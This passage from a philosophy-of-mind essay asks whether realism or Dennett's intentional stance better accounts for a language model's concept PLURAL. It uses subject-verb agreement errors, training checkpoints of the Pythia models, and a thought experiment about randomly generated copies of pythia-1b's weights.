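Choosing between realism and Dennett's view probably makes no difference to what we predict about a frozen model. A realist who thinks that the number state means PLURAL and a follower of Dennett who uses PLURAL because it predicts best will expect the same verbs and the same results from interventions. Suppose that changing a model's activations to match geography helped it as much as changing them to match word patterns. The realist could keep looking for the fact that decides between the two descriptions, but the follower of Dennett would have no reason to continue once new cases stopped separating them.

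A theory of content does lead to predictions about a model that is still learning. If the response to "The key to the cabinets in the hallways" is an error by the standard of training, it should become rarer as training continues on text in which most writers use "is". The description "plural or followed by two plural nouns" fits the present model perfectly but gives no reason to expect this decline. Researchers could check for it in the Pythia models, which come with saved copies from many points in training. If the response did fade, "plural, with errors that training reduces" might be the shortest description of the whole series, even though the longer rule describes a single copy better.

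This would give a follower of Dennett a notion of error that doesn't depend on the observer's purpose. Errors would be the departures that the system's own learning tends to remove. This wouldn't satisfy every realist, because a mistake that training never corrects would not count as an error, and neither would a false belief shared by everyone who writes the training text.

Suppose a random number generator produced a file identical to pythia-1b's weights. The two models would have the same activations and prefer the same verbs. By Dennett's test, both have the concept PLURAL. On a strict teleological theory, only the trained model has it, although according to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, a system without an evolutionary past can acquire content once it begins to learn from feedback. If both copies went through the same further training, they would change in the same way, so even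 the test with continued learning wouldn't distinguish them.
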